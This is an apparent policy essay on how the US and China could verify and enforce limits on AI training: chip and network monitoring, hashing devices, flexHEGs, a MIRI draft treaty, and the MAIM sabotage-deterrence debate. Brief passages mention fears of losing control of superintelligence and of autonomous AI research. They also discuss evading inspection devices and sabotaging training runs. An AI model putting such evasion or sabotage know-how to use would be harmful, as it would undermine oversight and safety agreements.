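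Inspectors might be able to verify limits on training by checking the cables between chips, without seeing the code. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, while a finished model that answers questions sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of linking chips in groups of 128, with only a low-bandwidth connection between each group and the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. However, developers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which makes this method less reliable.

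Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Their device turns each piece of data into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The inspecting government stores only the hashes. If it later wants to verify a record, the owner sends the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether it matches the hash.

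An owner might try to smuggle information past the device by varying the timing of signals or using spare fields in the data packets. To prevent this, the device resends everything with new timing and fills those fields with random numbers that both governments help to choose. A splitter in the optical fibre sends the same light to the owner and the inspecting government, so the owner can see exactly what the inspectors receive, and neither side has to trust a processor the other has made.

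The device would make it hard to send a model out over the network after a forbidden training run, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a disk. In 2026 the device was only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

### Checks inside the chip

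A chip could also report on its own work. A feature called secure boot ensures that the chip runs only approved basic software, which could make it sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data it used. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because outside sensors provide only indirect evidence. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a test on a model without either seeing the other's material. Chips with versions of this feature are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

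Everyone in that pilot wanted it to succeed, but a government that meant to cheat would attack the chips. According to Intel, people found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would check compliance using a separate processor inside a case that disables the AI chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips it communicates with. Its designers could put security first, without the pressure AI chip designers face to prioritize speed.

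Each government would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they could design it together and justify every choice to each other, or fit two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip whenever the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. This would help protect against secret training, which needs many chips. But a thief might need only one compromised device to get a powerful model out, and inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

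### People who might talk

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people and need no new technology: whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would need many people to keep quiet. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence those employees, and could ask only agreed questions to protect trade secrets. A government could still staff a secret project with a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI is reducing the number of people such a project needs.

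| Method | What exists | How long the rest might take |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | In use at nuclear sites | Could start at once, given access |
| Satellite searches | Work well above about 10 megawatts | No clear way yet to find much smaller sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Could start quickly |
| Repeating samples of work | Methods with known gaps | Years of research |
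| Hashing all network traffic | A design | Several months for a demonstration |
| FlexHEGs added to existing chips | Designs | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Secure reporting built into chips | Commercial versions that attackers can probably break | Two to five years to develop, then up to four to produce new chips |

Funders have spent little to close these gaps. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware.

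Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring would keep a pause worth policing for almost 32 months instead of 19. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth policing at all.

### One draft agreement in detail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, combines most of these methods in its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses. The highest limit is 10²⁴, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

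| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴, for a new model | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve in writing |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without a report |

The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these groups. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated samples of work would show what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check well enough. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since it already runs more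 than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites worldwide.

At military and intelligence sites, inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated checks. This would protect secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat would likely put its forbidden project at one of these sites.

By the draft's own figures, the cap would be hard to police. Sixteen H100s would take two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach it. At the same rate, 1,000 hidden H100s would take 12 days and 100 in a container would take four months, and satellites would probably not find either group. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run using less than 4 percent of its chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for almost everything it did.

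A higher cap would be much easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would set the cap at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s more than three years, or 100,000 about four months, and a site with 100,000 is hard to hide. But a higher cap would allow more capable models, and the institute set its cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

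The draft also cites an estimate that more efficient training cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which would weaken a cap over time. At that pace, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer would not have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Developers can also spread one run across many small data centres, each of which looks harmless.

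For these reasons the institute would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check that they had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which would help inspectors, but that AI is likely to automate much of the work. Banning research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and democratic governments would find it harder to defend.

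In 2025 the institute thought that existing models could probably do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors would now also have to check what finished models were working on, which the draft describes as harder.

The institute sketches six possible stages, since it does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the first, the United States and China begin tracking chips and declare some uses of AI off limits. They promise, for example, not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they open secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the inspections, and the full agreement follows in the fourth. The last two stages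 are about learning to make superintelligence safe and then building it. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but not on the chip declarations in the first.

### When hackers attack the checking system

Anyone who stole the register would learn where a country kept its AI chips, how many it had and how they were connected. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of what the chips did are much more sensitive, because they include the models. The safest arrangement is for owners to keep these records and for inspectors to hold only the hashes, so that someone who broke into the inspectors' computers would learn very little.

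Hashes also expose later forgery, because changing a single character of a record changes its hash. But they cannot show who made the change. Hackers from a third country could corrupt an honest owner's records so that the owner failed the next check and appeared to have cheated. Owners could protect themselves by keeping several copies offline, at some expense. A record that was false from the beginning would still match its hash, so inspectors would have to keep repeating samples of the work.

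If a sensor failed and nobody could establish why, the institute's draft would require the owner to switch off the chips that inspectors could no longer check. A cheat would gain nothing by cutting a cable, but a hacker could shut down a rival's data centre by disabling its sensors. Baker and colleagues describe a more gradual response. The inspecting government would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring, and only then require a temporary pause. This would prevent some unnecessary shutdowns but give a real cheat more time.

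The sensors might also be spying on the host country, as Iran suggested about the cameras at Karaj. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample and limit what the devices can transmit. Keeping the devices off the internet would make them much harder to attack from a distance, but inspectors might have to collect the readings in person and could learn of a violation too late. If both sides used the same design, someone who found a flaw in it might be able to disable the sensors in both countries. Combining different kinds of equipment, such as power meters and network monitors, would be safer because a single flaw would be unlikely to affect both.

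Remote off switches would be the most dangerous part of the system to lose control of. The institute's draft mentions, but does not adopt, switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. A hacker who obtained the codes could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such command. This would make the codes harder to misuse, but one party could then block a justified shutdown.

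Some secrets would leak even if nobody broke in. Daley points out that a series of routine compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to a rival that also studied satellite images and hiring. AI makes such inferences easier, and a government has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in data handed over today. The government may share less as a result, which leaves the rival less certain of its compliance and more likely to demand further access.

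To slow this cycle, Daley wants inspections to have what he calls filterability. Inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could protect a country's secrets from a foreign intelligence service.

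## What would deter cheating, and would the threat of sabotage help?

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run can only report it. To deter cheating, other governments then have to leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. The most drastic way is to wreck the project. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

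### From spying to missile strikes

The proposal starts from the prediction that a government that sees a rival about to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) will fear that the rival will use it to dominate everyone else or will lose control of it. Either fear is a reason to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will feel this pressure whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it, so they should at least make their responses predictable.

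The responses would escalate. Spies would first watch the rival's laboratories and data centres. If they found a threatening project, hackers would secretly degrade its training runs. If the project continued, open cyberattacks would follow, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival could back down, and the attacker could see whether the milder measure had been enough.

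Under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival before it has done any harm, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Mazarr objects that this reverses what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to something more stable and easier to verify.

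They also present the threat of sabotage as a route to an agreement. Wary rivals would not accept a halt in development unless someone could detect and block violations, and governments will not rush to admit inspectors without a strong reason. In this account, the fear of sabotage gives them that reason.

### Would anyone see the violation in time?

The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks the gap could be days or weeks.

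Even with months to spare, foreign spies might not know when a laboratory had crossed the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, considers this the main flaw. AI takes over research gradually, so no single day's progress justifies an attack. A company that only wants its model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a model can gain abilities after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and satellite pictures.

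IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries rather than on any particular level of ability. A spy would therefore have to measure both countries' abilities.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique along these lines. They doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. According to Mazarr, they feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

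Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also expect governments to clarify their limits by talking to each other. But the grid example works partly because everybody would notice a blackout. A vague threat does little harm when the offence is obvious, and an intelligence recursion could look like ordinary work at a software company.

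An agreement could provide a better trigger for sabotage. Inspectors can measure the compute in a declared data centre much more easily than they can judge how independently its AI works, and the MIRI essay also favours drawing the line at chip manufacture or large concentrations of chips. The essay points out that the original proposal is circular, because it expects the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. This problem would largely disappear if the two countries had accepted inspections for other reasons. The threat may therefore be more useful for keeping an agreement than for getting one.

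### Would sabotage stop the project?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. The hardware is also difficult to attack, because the chips sit in many places and vary in design, and operators who saw an attack spreading could switch off the power. Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, damaged only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges. The MIRI essay gives a first-hand account of exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop them.

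Missiles would do more damage, but the RAND critics say neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced work needs huge data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. It also needs chips from a supply chain that, they argue, a powerful state could block for months or years. They are probably right that an attacker would not need to hit everything, since few sites can host the largest training runs. The attacker's advantage will shrink if developers learn to spread a single run across many smaller sites.

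Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In a hypothetical case where a secret project costs 1 and success would bring 30, cutting its chance of success from 20 to 5 percent still leaves an average return of 1.5, which is more than the cost, so the project is still worth starting.

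Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow the rival and make it spend money on defences. Under an agreement, a state caught cheating could also lose the agreement's benefits. In the same example, the state makes an average profit of 0.5, so if discovery would also end an agreement worth 10 to it, cheating would lose on average once the chance of discovery exceeded 5 percent. The loss of the agreement's benefits would then be the main deterrent, and sabotage would supplement it.

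Stealing a rival's model might work better than destroying it. A commenter defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests that theft is a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft destroys nothing and is harder to mistake for the start of a war. But it also gives another government the dangerous model, which doesn't help if the parties agreed to a cap because they feared such models.

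### Would it stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader deciding whether to sabotage an American data centre would have to consider that, and might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In that case, the threat of sabotage would fail because Washington would not believe it.

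How certain a government must be of a threat before it attacks depends on the weapon. Suppose it considers domination by a rival as bad as a war, and that a missile strike would stop the rival's project half the time but start a war 15 percent of the time. Striking makes sense only if the government thinks the project has more than a 30 percent chance of leading to domination. A covert cyberattack might stop the project only 20 percent of the time, but if it started a war only 2 percent of the time, it would make sense at any chance of domination above 10 percent. Governments would therefore use covert methods often and on weak evidence, while the methods most likely to work would remain the hardest to threaten credibly.

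Better security for AI projects would push governments towards more violent attacks on them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But criminals and North Korean hackers could exploit the weaknesses this leaves. A company would also have to explain to its shareholders why it had left a model worth billions of dollars easy to attack.

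Their broader defence is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since states were breaking into each other's networks long before anyone proposed the doctrine. But under MAIM, a leader who had publicly promised to sabotage a forbidden project would find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined when leaders would choose a preventive attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth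 and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to change things quickly and give the first country a lasting lead.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, attacks by the leader deserve at least as much attention as the usual scenario in discussions of MAIM, in which China, as the follower, sabotages the American leader. An agreement that kept the two countries roughly level would leave neither with a monopoly to defend, but the leader would have to give up the prospect of one. The finding is based on reasoning about scenarios, since no country has ever had AGI.

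### Could the victim tell enforcement from ordinary sabotage?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start a dangerous project, even if it will never learn who ruined it. A general fear of sabotage may deter developers in this way, but a penalty for breaking an agreement can change a government's behaviour only if the government knows what it did wrong and what would make the penalty stop.

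If a Chinese laboratory's training run keeps failing, the cause might be American enforcement, American cheating, a criminal, a third country or a software fault. If the laboratory is complying, Beijing will conclude that it is being attacked without cause. If the laboratory is cheating, Beijing may conclude that the Americans would have attacked anyway, so stopping would gain it nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that early escalations can themselves show a rival that it has crossed a line, but an attack that nobody admits to cannot do that reliably.

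The enforcing government could solve this by announcing its attack beforehand or admitting it afterwards. It would name the violation, set a deadline for ending it, and say what it would do next. That would distinguish enforcement from routine hacking, but it would give up the secrecy that makes sabotage easier and keeps it from escalating. The government would also have to stop its other sabotage. If American hackers were disrupting Chinese data centres every month for commercial or military advantage, Chinese officials would not believe that one disruption was a penalty under the agreement.

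Preparing to enforce the agreement through sabotage would also cause trouble because, as with power grids, hackers would need to get into the rival's data centres long before they had any reason to act. If defenders discovered the intrusion, they would find tools for wrecking a training run inside a laboratory that was keeping the rules. A government could promise to use its access only against a cheat, but its rival would have to trust that promise, and could reasonably suspect the government of also using the access to feed false readings to the inspectors. Relying on sabotage would therefore create some of the false alarms that could end the agreement.

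For these reasons, sabotage makes a poor routine penalty. It might still have some value as a last resort, even if no agreement mentions it, because each government knows that the other could try it against a project it considered a threat to its own survival.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Sabotage might punish a cheat, but it could also hit an honest party, so an agreement has to make preventive attacks unattractive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this.

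A country can protect its AI industry by hardening sites, intercepting attacks, hiding targets and keeping spare capacity. These measures work whether or not the rival believes any promise, but the country has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. If an attack costs almost nothing, even a small chance of success may make it worth trying.

A country can also threaten to retaliate. Threatening to respond in kind may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could be willing to accept damage to its own weaker AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's. A threat to answer a limited attack with something worse is less credible, and threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Mueller therefore regards better attribution as clearly desirable, because it would deter secret attacks without making anyone else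 less safe.

Reassurance aims to make a rival prefer the existing situation to attacking. Governments could reassure rivals by sharing technology, being open about their projects or leaving some of their AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller observes that China may not need much persuading. If it plans to let the Americans make the discoveries and then apply them faster, destroying American laboratories would be counterproductive, though spying on them would not.

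These approaches can conflict, because a country cannot make its data centres both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Hiding them is a particular problem under an agreement, since inspectors have to know where the chips are. Spare power supplies, backup copies and stronger buildings would protect a declared site without making it harder to inspect.

### Milder penalties

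A government that catches another cheating can immediately suspend its own duties under the agreement, and can do so on its own. It gives up only benefits that the cheating had already put at risk. But suspending a cap on training would be hard to undo, because both sides would keep any models they trained, so it would be better to suspend joint research or access to a shared data centre first. Even that would do little to deter a state that expected to gain a decisive lead within months.

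Any government can impose sanctions if the cheating state depends on its markets or banks. Leaders can announce sanctions in a day, but the damage usually takes months or years to build up. The threat of sanctions helped persuade China to negotiate in 2015. They work poorly against a state that is already under heavy sanctions, and a large economy like China or the United States can retaliate. Governments may also decide that trade matters more than punishing the cheating, as the US government did over Salt Typhoon.

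Cutting off access to chips is a penalty more closely related to the offence. The United States and the allies that host the leading chipmakers and their suppliers could stop deliveries quickly, though the cheat would keep the chips it already had. The penalty weakens as China builds its own supply chain, and China could not use it against the United States in the same way. Washington had also been restricting China's access to advanced chips for years before it tightened its controls again in November 2026, so it had already withheld much of what it could threaten to withhold. To use chips as a penalty, it would have to loosen its controls when an agreement began and be ready to tighten them after a proven violation.

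Shared benefits instead give each party something valuable for as long as it complies. Mueller finds that rewards tend to work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, and when the agreement gives neither side much to gain by backing out. In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, where winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20, accelerating alone is worth 16 to a country. If the winner shared enough to make losing worth 60, accelerating alone would be worth only 8. With a shared danger of 10, that change would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries could settle on restraint.

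A laboratory that lets a partner use a medical model over the internet can end the service within minutes if the partner cheats, but a partner with its own copy can keep using it. A promise to share after winning the race is weak, because the winner would no longer need the loser's cooperation. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. Penalties and incentives that look large today may seem trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. Sharing would therefore have to start while both sides still had something to offer.

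Mazarr would rely less on penalties. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence on AI dangers, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and, most centrally, make their societies much harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to ride out a rival's advances, without trying to slow AI down. Other RAND research suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it handled AI's risks better. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

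Either country could start on most of this without the other's consent, though it would take years to finish. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps, as he expects, so that no country suddenly becomes unbeatable. If he is wrong, stronger power grids and hospitals would not protect a country from a rival with an overwhelming military lead. His plan would support rules against attacking infrastructure better than it would support a cap on training, which could conflict with his call for continued investment. He also proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make inspections harder.

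| Measure | Who can apply it | How fast | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | States with skilled hackers or long-range weapons | Hours to months, after long preparation | Against dispersed projects and finished models; it may start a war |
| Suspending duties | Any injured party | At once | Against a state close to a decisive lead |
| Sanctions | States whose markets the cheat needs | Announced in days, felt over months or years | Against isolated states and very large economies |
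| Cutting off chips | The United States and its chipmaking allies | At once for new chips | Against states with large stocks or their own factories |
| Withholding shared benefits | Whoever provides them | Minutes for a service, never for a copied model | Against a state that expects to win everything alone |
| Restraint and resilience | Each state for itself | Years | Against a sudden, overwhelming advantage |

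None of the milder measures would reliably stop a state that was about to win a race it considered decisive. They are more likely to work earlier, when a cheating state still has years of trade, chips and cooperation to lose. An agreement therefore needs inspections that find violations early, because the same penalty would deter much less if it came a year later.

### Outsiders, companies and new leaders

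States outside an agreement have no duties to suspend and no shared benefits to lose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a ban on superintelligence that would let only members own or operate AI chips that could contribute to building it. The United States and China, with the chipmaking countries, could probably enforce this against most outsiders, but not easily against each other. The draft notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it.

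An outsider could also attack the members. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. It could instead secretly sabotage a Chinese data centre and let Beijing blame Washington. This would be easier if the United States had a declared policy of sabotaging Chinese data centres.

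A private company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, and foreigners may assume that the government was behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. The draft treaty would require each government to outlaw prohibited training on its territory and to halt and report any such run it found. An honest government could clear itself by doing so. Its police can also close a data centre faster and more safely than a foreign missile strike can. The other parties could set a deadline for the closure and treat only a refusal or an unexplained delay as the state's own violation.

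Someone has to decide whether a violation has occurred. The draft would create a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority could order a special inspection. No state would have a veto, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. That also gives both a reason to reject the draft.

A government may sincerely promise to hold back, but its successor may not keep that promise, and even the same leaders may change their minds once they have overwhelming power. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem. China also can't count on American voters to punish a president for breaking a promise to it, particularly if the United States seemed to gain. The paper considers measures that would make domination physically difficult whoever was in office, but the more effective ones depend on technology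 that does not exist yet. It adds that a rival might not need permanent guarantees if it expected to catch up in a few years.

A new government can also misuse penalties, either by ignoring a serious violation or by punishing a state that has complied, as the United States did when it left the Iran deal in 2018. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which inspectors' findings trigger which penalties, and what the accused state must do to end them. Small penalties that are easy to reverse, such as a pause in chip deliveries, could start automatically. People who have seen the evidence should still have to approve anything that might lead to war.
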